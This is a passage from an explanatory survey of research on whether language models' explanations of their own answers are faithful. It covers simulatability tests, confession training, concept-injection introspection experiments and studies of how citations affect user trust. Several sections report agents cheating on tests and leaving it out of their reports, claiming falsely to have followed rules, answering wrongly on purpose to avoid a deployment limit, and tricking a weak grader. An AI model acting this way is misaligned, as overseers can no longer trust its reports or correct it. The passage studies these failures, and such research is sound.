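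The models chose a financial advisor for each of 100 invented clients, described by 18 details, or rated how risky each of 100 prompts was. They also ranked the three factors from a fixed list that had influenced them most. Pawar and colleagues count eight models, but four are GPT-5.4 at different reasoning levels.

The models' rankings agreed only loosely with the measurements. For the choice of advisor, the average rank correlation was 0.35 for both necessity and sufficiency. For the risk ratings, it was 0.43 for necessity and 0.58 for sufficiency. In about 58% of the advisor responses, a factor the model left out scored higher than the weakest factor it named.

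The first factor a model named usually affected its choice. Changing it led to a different advisor 73% of the time, compared with 58% for the second and 48% for the third. Changing the strongest factor the model didn't name did so 70% of the time. This comparison is a little unfair to the models because it uses the highest of 15 scores, each based on three reruns, and some of those high scores were probably luck.

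The risk ratings show how such explanations could mislead someone monitoring a system. The factor models named most often was a jailbreak attempt (an attempt to get around a model's rules), but harmful requests and requests for illegal advice affected the ratings more. A reviewer who counted the stated reasons would therefore have misjudged what drove the ratings.

The engineer can also ask the model itself to write the edit. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) did this with ten open models with 1 billion to more than 70 billion parameters. Each model classified a text, such as a film review, then tried to change its own classification by editing the text as little as possible, and finally classified the edited version. Larger models succeeded more often, and each doubling in size was associated with a gain of 12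 percentage points.

Even a successful edit may reveal little about a particular model. Replacing "wonderful" with "dreadful" in a film review would probably change any competent model's classification, so a model could find that edit through its general knowledge of language. The edit from 14 to 10 months is more informative because it would change the answer of an agent that followed the policy but not of one that followed the FAQ.

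### Predicting other answers

An explanation can also be useful if it shows how the model would answer similar questions. Researchers call this simulatability, and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) treats it as a measure of an explanation's usefulness. Mayne and colleagues made it the basis of a test of faithfulness:

1. A model answers a question and explains its answer.
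2. The researchers choose a second question that differs from the first in at most two details.
3. Another language model, the predictor, sees both questions and the first answer. It predicts the second answer, once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The original model answers the second question, which shows whether each prediction was right.

If predictors are already right most of the time, an explanation has little room to help. Mayne and colleagues therefore divide the improvement in accuracy by the largest improvement possible, and call the result normalized simulatability gain:

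$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.78, the gain is 0.08/0.30, or about 0.27, which means the explanations removed roughly a quarter of the errors. A negative gain means the explanations made the predictions worse.

The test covered 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets. Each question had two possible answers, such as whether a patient has heart disease or whether an employee is likely to leave a company soon. Five language models served as predictors. The explanations improved the average accuracy for every model tested, with normalized gains of 11% to 37%. These are the results for ten of the models:

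| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalized gain | Highly misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8% | 70.1% | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5 nano | 69.5% | 79.5% | 32.8% | 8.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
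| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.0% | 79.5% | 26.8% | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

Very small models did worst, but beyond a modest size there was no clear trend. The highest gain, 36.5%, came from Gemma 3 4B, which has only 4 billion parameters.

Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, whoever wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations helped more in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The researchers conclude that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. But across the five families, the substitutes provided about nine-tenths of the benefit, so most of it did not depend on self-knowledge. For the GPT-5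 family, the gain was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with other models'.

The explanations also reduced how often the predictors wrongly predicted a change when the original model gave the same answer to both questions, from 17–39% of the time to 12–20%. Some of the gain may therefore come from the predictors predicting a change less readily. The two strongest predictors improved by only about 5 percentage points, compared with 11 to 12 for the others.

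The last column of the table covers explanations that led all five predictors to the wrong answer. GPT-5.2 gave one for a dilemma about a car that would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. The model chose to continue, explaining that since the numbers were equal it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and the women, the model chose to swerve into the men. Anyone who believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would continue straight. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

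Explanations were least useful for such moral dilemmas, with an average gain of 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for diabetes. Gemma 3 12B's explanations of its moral choices made predictions worse, with a score of −30.4%. When the models predicted people's incomes, however, misleading explanations were more common if the second question changed a person's education or occupation, but not if it changed their race or sex, so the models did not seem to be hiding social bias in general.

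Mayne and colleagues tested choices between two options, mostly based on short profiles from tables of data. Their models did not search, choose among documents or use tools. The researchers also varied whether the explanation came before or after the answer, so the results cover more than explanations requested afterwards. An average gain is also weak evidence that a particular explanation is faithful. An explanation might help someone predict what the HR agent would tell other employees, yet name the wrong document as its source.

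### Reasons for doubt

Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt both self-explanations and the usual tests of them, partly because altered inputs can make a model behave in unusual ways. Mayne and colleagues partly avoid this problem by using real profiles that differ slightly, instead of deleting words from a text. But their test counts an explanation as faithful if it helps an observer predict the model's behaviour, and an explanation can do that without describing how the model reached its answer. A good score is therefore much stronger evidence of what the model will do next than of why it gave its last answer.

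Other recent results are less encouraging. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that when models were given only a description of a situation and said how they would behave, their answers hardly predicted what they did. The predictive score was +0.04 for direct questions and +0.22 when models compared two situations. Questions about AI assistants in general scored +0.16, so even the better result may mostly reflect what models know about AI assistants rather than about themselves. The models also understated their harmful behaviour. Predicting behaviour from a description is harder than explaining an answer already in the context, but users often ask agents for both.

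*I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) tested models that work with both images and text. Each model received either the image or the text and predicted how its answer would change if it also received the other. Across 64 comparisons using alternative wordings of the request, the answers changed more than predicted in 52 and less than predicted in 4. An HR agent that had read only the FAQ might likewise underestimate how much its answer would change if it also read the current policy.

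### Will an agent admit that it broke the rules?

Agents often finish a task with a report to the user, where they can disclose any rule they broke. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) examined 467 runs in which agents cheated on a test that contradicted their instructions. The agents recognized the conflict in their reasoning in 97% of these runs, but disclosed it even partly in only 55% of their reports. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which covers 44 model versions, estimates that agents mentioned the faulty test in 51% of reports after cheating, compared with 83% when they had not cheated.

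Some agents also make false statements about what they did. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) reports that Gemma 4 26B claimed to have followed the rules after 12 of 20 violations. Qwen 3.8 27B and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash never made this claim, but the samples included only 10 violations by Qwen and 5 by DeepSeek.

In December 2025, OpenAI introduced a method that trains a model to write a second output, called a confession, after its main answer. In the confession, the model lists the requirements for a good answer, reports with evidence whether it met them, and describes any uncertainties or conflicts between instructions. Training rewards the confession only for honesty, and the model keeps the reward it earned for the main answer even if it admits to cheating.

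A model could presumably try to deceive the judge of its confession too, but Barak and colleagues expect honesty to be easier. In their example, a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, so tricking the grader earns more reward. But once the model has cheated, it can easily show how, and a judge can easily verify the evidence. If an honest confession convinces the judge more than 50% of the time, it earns more than a lie that succeeds 50% of the time.

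This argument works best when a model knows that it has done something wrong. Barak and colleagues found that failures to confess were more common when the model was confused than when it had misbehaved on purpose. An HR agent that mistook the FAQ for the current policy might not report the error because it would be unaware of it.

In one experiment, a model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The letters were graded by a judge model that was bad at counting, and the writing model learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after its sentences even when the number was wrong. During training, the judge became worse at spotting failures in the letters, but the writing model's confessions approached 100% accuracy, even though the same weak judge graded them. In the published example, the confession admits that the sentences have the wrong lengths and mentions the numbers,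 but does not say that the model added them to fool the judge.

Barak and colleagues later compared confessions from before and after training, on tests unlike the training tasks. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to report that it had failed an objective and less likely to say that it was unsure. This improvement could come from either more careful checking or greater honesty.

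One test had the opposite result. The model learned that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%, and it sometimes answered questions wrongly on purpose. After training, it often admitted the wrong answers in its confessions without saying that it had been trying to stay below the limit.

A confession can therefore only partly replace other evidence about what caused an answer. When a second model had to judge whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer, it often did worse with the confession than with the chain of thought. Barak and colleagues also warn that the fixed format may miss problems nobody thought to ask about.

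Other researchers have trained models to report on themselves in different ways. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li et al. (2026) trained models to admit factual mistakes and then questioned them about hidden objectives. Their replies revealed those objectives nearly perfectly, with a detection score of 0.98 out of 1. The original model lied and scored 0. *Split Personality Training* (2026) puts an honest persona into a small set of extra weights that stay switched off during the main task, so training the persona cannot change how the model performs that task.

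Cheah and colleagues came closest to rewarding a faithful explanation of an ordinary answer. They inserted a word or phrase into a question and checked whether the answer changed. In their example question, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and a model answers that Jordan wants to help. If the word "secretly" is added before "stayed late", the model might answer that Jordan wants to take credit. During training, they rewarded the model for mentioning the insertion in its explanation if the insertion had changed the answer, and for leaving it out if the answer had stayed the same.

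Before training, whether an insertion changed the answer had almost no correlation with whether the explanation mentioned it. Training two models with 8 billion parameters raised the correlation to as much as 0.66, and to 0.69 on questions not used in training. The skill did not carry over well to other kinds of influence. Llama 3.1-8B, trained on random words, became slightly better at mentioning a user's opinion that had swayed it, but Qwen3-8B did not. A model trained to disclose one kind of influence may therefore still omit a different kind that changed its answer.

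### Wording, repetition and leading questions

Asking again can produce a different explanation. When Pawar and colleagues repeated a request for the top three factors with the same input and let the models use their own words, 93% of the entries changed in the advisor task and 86% in the risk task. The rates dropped to about 24% when the models had to choose from a fixed list, so probably most, but not all, of the changes were rephrasings. A model can also give the same wrong ranking every time, so consistency doesn't show that an explanation is correct.

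The wording of a request can matter a great deal or hardly at all. Mayne and colleagues told Qwen3-32B to act as a diagnosis assistant, a physician or a cardiologist in different versions of a prompt, and made similar changes for two other subjects. The gain stayed between 26% and 30%. In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, by contrast, the original prompt mentioned that a model could repeat its current answer if the missing input would add nothing. Removing this cue raised the median predicted rate of change on a set of films from 10.3% to 32.0%.

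A prompt can also make an explanation look better without making it more faithful. In one version of their experiment, Kalyvas and colleagues asked models to identify the evidence behind a classification before editing the text. The edits became smaller and more closely matched the evidence people had marked, but they changed the models' classifications less often. The simpler approach of asking for the edit in the same conversation as the original classification often worked best.

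Leading questions are especially risky because models tend to agree with users. If the employee asks, "Did you say yes because my manager approved it?", the agent may accept that reason whether or not it is true. Research on this situation is scarce, and the closest evidence comes from models' confessions. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) reports that confession rates varied greatly with the question. In one example, a model described harmful goals that nobody had trained into it, and most of the details came from the question.

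Some models make false confessions much more often than others. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B was asked about four traits it had not been trained to have, and it admitted to each one in 17.5% to 20% of its answers to the relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so in 0% to 2.5%. An engineer can reduce the risk by starting with a neutral question, such as "What decided your answer?", and asking it in several separate copies of the conversation. If she then asks about the manager, she should also ask about an irrelevant cause to see whether the agent accepts that too.

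### Treating an explanation as an argument

Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that people treat self-explanations as arguments to evaluate, not as accurate reports of how a model reached its conclusion. A medical system could present the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor. In the leave case, the agent's argument is that the policy requires 12 months of service and the employee has 14. She can check the first claim in P1 and the second in her contract. If both are true, she is entitled to the leave, even if neither influenced the agent's answer.

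Yet Herrewijnen and colleagues also say that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. This claim is too strong for the employee, but it holds for the engineer. If she believes the agent applied the 12-month rule, she will see no reason to correct the FAQ, and the agent may tell the next person with 10 months of service that he can carry over leave too.

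## Does a model have any access to its own workings?

The HR agent's explanation that the 12-month rule decided its answer may draw on some internal record of how it reached "yes", or it may be the reason a sensible HR clerk would give. The wording would be the same either way. Researchers use the term "introspection" for a model's reports about itself that depend on its internal state, and not only on text that anyone could read.

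### The argument from text prediction

The sceptical argument has three premises:

1. A model writes an explanation in the same way as it writes an answer, by predicting one word after another.
2. It learned to do this largely from human writing, which is full of people explaining their own decisions.
3. Nothing in that training required an explanation to match the model's own computation.

The model will therefore write what a person would probably say in its place, whether or not this is true of the model. Sarkar (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that a request for an explanation simply runs the model again. If details of the earlier run are not available to the model, he writes, it is "theoretically impossible" for the explanation to reflect them. He proposes calling such texts "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they seem to describe.

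The first premise is true, but predicting words doesn't prevent a model from being accurate when the information is available, as when it correctly repeats a rule from a document. There is good reason to accept the second, since Lindsey (2026) notes in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that training data gives models "a playbook" for acting as if they could introspect. The third holds for ordinary training on text, though developers can add training that rewards accurate self-reports. Sarkar's stronger conclusion, that accuracy is impossible, depends on his "if" condition, which is false for most language models.

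### What the model can still read

Barak and colleagues pointed out that a model explaining its answer can use its activations (the numbers its layers compute) from when it wrote that answer. When the HR agent writes "because", it can use both the word "yes" and what it computed while writing it. But each layer can use only what had reached that same layer at earlier words, so a result that first appears near the end of the network leaves few layers to process it further.

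In some products, the developer has a second model write the explanation. That model receives only text, so it has no access to the workings of the model that gave the answer. A model explaining its own answer also has no access to its earlier processing of anything the harness deleted from the context before the user asked why.

Access is possible, then, in the ordinary case where the same model continues the same conversation, but it may go unused.

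### A wrong account of addition

The best-known evidence against introspection comes from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out that the last digit was 5, and the model combined the two to get 95. When asked how it had done this, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

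The sceptical argument predicts this, because textbooks explain carrying and nobody writes down the method the model used. The explanation is also a correct way to add the numbers, so a reader has nothing to object to.

The tracing relies on transcoders, which stand in for parts of the model. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) note in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* that researchers train transcoders separately, so the tracing may not exactly match the model's own computation. Some details of the two pathways may therefore be wrong.

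Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) tested whether models can introspect about language. The probabilities a model assigns to sentences give a measure of what it has learned about grammar, without anyone having to ask it. They found that a model's stated judgments matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a very similar model. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, reach a conclusion more favourable to introspection, and note that the models in the earlier study were fairly small.

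### Predicting oneself

A model with access to its own workings should predict its own behaviour better than an outsider can. Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own answers and trained a second model on a record of the first model's answers. The first model predicted its own answers more accurately than the second model did.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that this shows access to something an outsider lacks. But a model could succeed by silently working out the start of its answer and reading off the result, without representing anything about itself. They think introspection requires a model to represent its own state, for example as "I guessed that answer", and not merely to have that state.

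Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, tested models without the special training, for example by asking them to name a particular word of a reply they had not yet written, with no reasoning allowed. Across four kinds of task, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). GPT-5.2 was also asked to predict which side of an ethical dilemma it would choose after reasoning. Its predictions were closer to its eventual choices than its immediate answers were. This could reflect self-knowledge, or the question may have prompted a more careful answer. Naphade and colleagues found that this kind of prompt spread an open model's attention more widely over the text, which fits the second explanation at least as well. Mayne and colleagues found that models' own explanations had a small advantage over substitutes, which also suggests some self-knowledge.

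Other apparent evidence of such access has not held up when models were compared with systems that lack it. In one type of experiment, researchers sort a model's internal states into two groups and ask the model to predict which group its state for a new sentence will fall into. Singh and colleagues built simple classifiers that used only the input words, before any layer had processed them, and did as well as the models. The models could therefore have been classifying the sentences rather than their own states.

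Plunkett and colleagues (2025) came closer to the kind of explanation a user wants. According to Singh and colleagues, the Plunkett team trained models to make choices using random weights for different features, then asked the models how much each feature mattered. An HR model might learn to give length of service three times the weight of job grade. The models reported the weights accurately, though they could not have worked out random weights from common sense. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have been recalling a stored fact about themselves instead of observing a decision as they made it. A person can similarly know that she usually picks the window seat without having watched herself choose one today. With that sort of knowledge, an agent could tell the employee how it tends to treat leave questions, but not which document determined its answer to hers.

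### Inserting a concept

In most of these experiments nobody knows for certain what the model's internal state was. Lindsey got around this by creating the state himself. He recorded a model's activations as it read "Tell me about bread", and subtracted the average for other words. The result is a list of numbers, *v*, that stands for bread. He then added it to the activations *h* in one layer while the model answered a question:

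$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here *α* sets the strength. In the prompt, the researchers told the model that they could inject "thoughts" and asked whether it detected one. To succeed, the model had to say it noticed something before it mentioned the concept, since otherwise it could have inferred the concept from its own words.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best injection layer and strength. It reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection. The same injections did not make it say yes to unrelated questions whose answer was no, which is evidence against a general bias toward "yes".

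In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the model replied that there was no injected thought and that the ocean remained calm. When the prompt asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without describing the experiment, only 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had recognised the injection. Lindsey also warns that successful replies often contained colourful details about how the thought felt, which he could not verify and which may be invented.

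Another of Lindsey's experiments bears more directly on explanations given afterwards. He inserted the word "bread" as Claude's reply in a conversation where it made no sense, then asked Claude whether it had meant to say it. Claude normally called the word an accident. When Lindsey injected the concept of bread into Claude's activations from before the reply, Claude accepted the word as intended. It was evidently consulting its earlier activity and not only the transcript. Such access can also mislead, since Claude claimed an intention that Lindsey had planted.

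*Latent Introspection* (2026) ran a stricter test of access to earlier activity. It injected concepts into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model only while the model read the conversation, and stopped before the model answered. At first, the model reported an injection in only 0.3% of cases. The rate rose to roughly 40% when the prompt explained how a model could detect an injection. Lederman and Mahowald accept that traces of the injection persisted, but object that a trace can make a concept more likely to appear in the answer without the model having recognised it.

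### Noticing that something is wrong, but not what

Lederman and Mahowald repeated Lindsey's main experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) repeated it with 500 concepts on Gemma 3 27B, and also on a version of Gemma that the researchers had modified to remove its tendency to refuse requests.

| Model | Noticed an injection | Named the concept | False alarms |
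|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, refusals removed | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

The Qwen and Llama figures come from whichever layer gave the best result in each column, and they exclude incoherent replies. Their false-alarm rates are also based on few trials. Zero false alarms in 30 trials is compatible with a true rate of nearly 10%.

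Models detected an injection far more often than they could name the injected concept. When Qwen guessed wrong, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time, whatever the researchers had injected, and "apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess. Qwen's wrong guesses came about 12 words into its reply, while correct ones often came much later. When the researchers stopped injecting before the reply began, Qwen still detected the injection about as often, but it mentioned the right concept much less often if the injection had been in the middle or later layers. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect something unusual and then make up what it was, unless the continuing injection pushes the right word into the reply. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's (1977) influential account of how people notice that something has affected them and invent the cause.

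Some "yes" answers do not reflect detection. At one injection setting, Qwen said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. In 16.3% of coherent replies, it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said "yes" more often to the real question at that setting, but at many layers it was just as likely to say that a different model had received an injection.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found that some components in Gemma respond to the injection and switch off others that would otherwise produce a default "no". Naming the concept depends mostly on different components, in later layers. Before Gemma was trained as an assistant, its answers reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. In another model, whose training stages are public, the ability to tell the difference appeared only when developers trained the model to prefer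 better answers over worse ones, not when they trained it to copy human examples. This is some evidence against the sceptical argument that introspective talk is an imitation of human text.

### Is it introspection?

Singh and colleagues suspected that the models were detecting anything unusual. They added trials that left the activations unchanged but put a visible manipulation in the prompt, such as "You are obsessed with X". Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had both done well on the original test, often reported this as an injected thought. The models still could not tell the cases apart when given a third option, that the text had manipulated them. Llama mostly chose "injection", and Qwen tended to say that nothing had happened. Singh and colleagues conclude only that success on the original test doesn't show that models can introspect, which leaves open whether they can.

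Yes-or-no questions are a further concern. According to Zou and colleagues, *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) found that part of the effect of injections is just to make "yes" more likely, although some ability remained in a harder test with ten sentences.

Zou and colleagues therefore asked models where a concept had been injected. They showed a model ten labelled words, injected a concept at one of them or at none, and scored only the first word of the answer. Guessing among the ten would be right 10% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 44%, Qwen3 4B 54% and Gemma 3 12B 66%. A bias toward answering "yes" can't produce these scores, because it wouldn't help a model pick the right location. But the researchers used only the 300 concepts that had worked best in earlier trials, so the rates would be lower for concepts in general. False alarms were also common, averaging from 11% of trials without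 an injection for Qwen to 37% for Llama. When the researchers used digits as labels and shuffled them, Llama reported an injection in 87% of the trials that had none.

They also argue that detecting an anomaly can count as introspection if the report depends on an internal change and does not simply translate that change into words. Their disagreement with Singh and colleagues is partly about the definition. For someone who wants an explanation, it matters more that, on either view, a signal that something unusual has happened does not explain why the model gave its answer.

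A denial is worth even less. Suppose a model reports 20% of injections, never raises a false alarm and receives an injection in half of its runs. When it says that it noticed nothing, the chance that there was an injection is still

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 \times 0.5 + 1 \times 0.5} \approx 0.44$$

### Training a model to explain itself

Models that haven't been trained to explain themselves may have access to their own workings but seldom use it. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models on the results of experiments on the models' own workings. In one task, Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions that ended with a hint such as "Hint: B". The researchers removed the hint to see whether the answer changed. They then trained Qwen to predict whether its answer would change and, if so, to what.

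| Model making the prediction about Qwen3-8B | Fully correct |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, after training | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after the same training | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, without training | 8.9% |

The untrained model's score is the relevant one for products on sale. That model predicted that removing the hint would change its answer only 8.6% of the time, although the questions were chosen so that the answer would change in about half of them. The trained model did much better, and it also outperformed an outside model given the same training. In a second task, the trained model predicted the effect of replacing some of its internal activity and was fully correct 64% of the time, compared with 54% for Llama.

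A third task suggests that similar internal activity is enough to give a model this advantage, so "self-knowledge" may overstate it. Models described what kinds of text activated particular features inside Llama 3.1 8B. Llama 3 8B, an earlier model, described them just as well as Llama 3.1 8B itself did (77.0 and 76.2 out of 100), while Qwen scored 70.3.

Li and colleagues scored the explanations against a frozen copy of the model from before training. Because training also changes the model, it could in principle learn to describe its earlier behaviour rather than its current behaviour. More encouragingly, Guo, Ruis and colleagues report in *Introspective Coupling* that, after learning to explain the predictions of similar models, models often described their own current behaviour more faithfully than the behaviour in their training examples. This happened only while the two behaviours remained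 sufficiently alike.

Good training examples are hard to get because researchers seldom know the true reason for a model's behaviour. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues therefore implant known behaviours, such as playing down medical problems, in many copies of a model. They use these copies to train a small add-on that reports what a model has learned.

### If the model won't explain itself

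An engineer with access to a model's weights can also try to read the reasons for its answers directly. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this adds to what can be learned from the model's behaviour and explanations. The researchers trained 720 copies of a 2-billion-parameter model, each to follow a hidden rule based on one to four of ten listed facts. For instance, a model might decide whether to approve a car purchase based on the car's year and horsepower. Some copies learned to state their true rule, some learned to state a false one, and the rest received no training in explanation.

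Another language model then received ten of the copy's decisions and had to predict the others. In some runs, it also received the copy's explanation or the output of one interpretability tool.

| What the predictor received | True explanations | False explanations | No explanation training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Also the model's explanation | 81.8% | 73.1% | 76.4% |
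| Also the best tool, RelP | 79.4% | 78.7% | 79.7% |

RelP estimates how much each fact affected the decision, using a refined form of the gradients described earlier for context attribution. Plain gradients helped a little less. Tools that list the concepts active inside the model, or map its circuits, did not reliably help. Zhong and colleagues found that these tools mostly detected which facts were present, not which ones mattered to the decision.

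A true explanation only a few words long thus improved predictions more than any of the tools did. A false one lowered accuracy by about 2 points, which is within the margin of error, perhaps because the ten decisions often contradicted it. The last column is relevant to introspection. These copies had learned a rule well enough to follow it at least 95% of the time, yet asking them why improved predictions by only 1.4 points, also within the margin of error. Plunkett and colleagues got much better reports of learned weights. The Pando models were very small, though, and had just practised answering yes or no 100,000 times, so they may have lost some ability to say anything else.

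The tools' advantage is also modest. A simple program, written with the knowledge that the rules were decision trees, searched for trees consistent with the ten decisions. It scored 78.5% on the copies with false explanations, practically the same as RelP, without using the model's internals.

### An ordinary answer from an agent

None of these experiments asked an agent to explain an answer it had reached through its own search. The hint task and the bread experiment come closest. They suggest that the HR agent's explanation could contain real information about how it reached "yes", but they don't give the employee a way to tell whether it does. Newer models may be better at reporting on their own workings, since Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best among the models Lindsey tested, but he found that among the others, more capable models did not do consistently better.

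The subject of an explanation matters. "I would have said no without the FAQ" describes the effect of an input. Models can learn to predict such effects, and the engineer can test the claim by removing the FAQ. Li and colleagues, who got the most accurate self-reports, still recommend checking them against such experiments when the stakes are high.

"I weighed the policy against the FAQ" is a claim about a process inside the model. The engineer can't test it by changing a document, because an agent that weighed the two might respond to every change in the same way as one that followed a simple preference for FAQs. She would need to trace the computation inside the model, as Anthropic did for addition.

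## Do sources and explanations help people judge answers?

The employee can't trace the computation behind "Yes, up to 5 days [P3]". She has to decide whether to plan her leave around the answer using only the answer itself, the citation and perhaps a few sentences of explanation. Her reliance on the agent is appropriate if she accepts its right answers and rejects its wrong ones. Greater trust does not make her reliance more appropriate if it leads her to accept more wrong answers along with more right ones.

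Suppose that every question has two possible answers and that a share *q* of the agent's answers are right. If a person accepts right answers at the rate *a*ᵣ and wrong answers at the rate *a*ᵥ, the share of questions she gets right is

$$\text{accuracy} = q\,a_r + (1-q)(1-a_v)$$

If half of the agent's answers are right, an explanation that makes a user 10 percentage points more likely to accept both right and wrong answers does not change how accurately she judges them. Studies of how people use AI answers measure stated trust, checking of sources, or accuracy, and one often changes without the others.

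### Adding links and explanations

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight factual questions each, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. Each question came with an answer from a fictional AI system called Theta. The researchers did not tell participants that half of the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links, both or neither, and each participant saw every combination once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. Participants could open the links but could not search the web.

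| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy if half of answers are right | Accuracy if 90% are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

The acceptance rates come from the experiment, and the accuracy figures were calculated with the formula. People accepted wrong answers so often partly because the researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong.

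Explanations led people to accept more answers, whether right or wrong. Links to sources led them to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, which is what appropriate reliance requires. When answers came with both, people accepted wrong ones almost as often as when answers came with neither.

The last column assumes that people would accept answers at the same rates from a more reliable system. Explanations would then help more than links, simply because most answers would be right. Someone who accepted every answer would score even higher, at 90%, but would never catch a mistake. High overall accuracy can therefore hide poor reliance, and it doesn't help an employee who gets a wrong answer.

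Confidence rose even when accuracy barely changed. After a wrong answer with an explanation and links, people rated their confidence in their own final answer at 5.61 out of 7, compared with 4.92 after a wrong answer with neither. The share who wanted to ask a follow-up question fell from 65.3% to 25.6%.

The experiment probably tested links under the best conditions. The pages were real and relevant, and most seemed accurate, so a person who opened one after reading a wrong answer had a fair chance of finding the mistake. An outdated page would only have made the wrong answer look right, as P2 would for the reply "No [P2]".

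Some of Theta's explanations contradicted themselves. One put more than two-thirds of South Americans in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. The contradictions arose by chance, in only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers, so something else about those three questions may account for part of the difference.

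Asking for more explanation did not help much either. In a smaller study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT, then tried again with prompts that asked it to explain further, provide sources or reconsider. They gave the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8.

### Trust in citations

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Participants saw either no citations, one or five. For part of the group, the links came from other participants' questions and had nothing to do with the answer.

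*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* found that trust averaged 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could be due to chance. In a statistical model in the paper's supplement, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and random ones by about 0.13.

There is only weak evidence that random citations raise trust, although the abstract reports that they did. Each of the two estimates has a standard error of about 0.09, and the statistical model treats ten ratings from one person as if they came from ten people, which makes the results look more certain than they are. It is safer to conclude that random citations did not lower trust in an answer compared with no citations.

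People checked the citations for only 193 (9.8%) of the 1,976 answers that had any. Checking meant hovering over a citation number to see the web address. People trusted the answers they checked less than the others. Checking may have lowered their trust, or, as Ding and colleagues expected, they may have checked because they already had doubts. Answers whose random citations people had checked were rated 7.55 on average, not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers without citations. Finding an irrelevant link had no clear effect on people's trust in later answers.

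The study shows that citations make people trust answers more. It did not measure whether the answers were correct, so it does not show whether that trust was justified.

### How often people open a source

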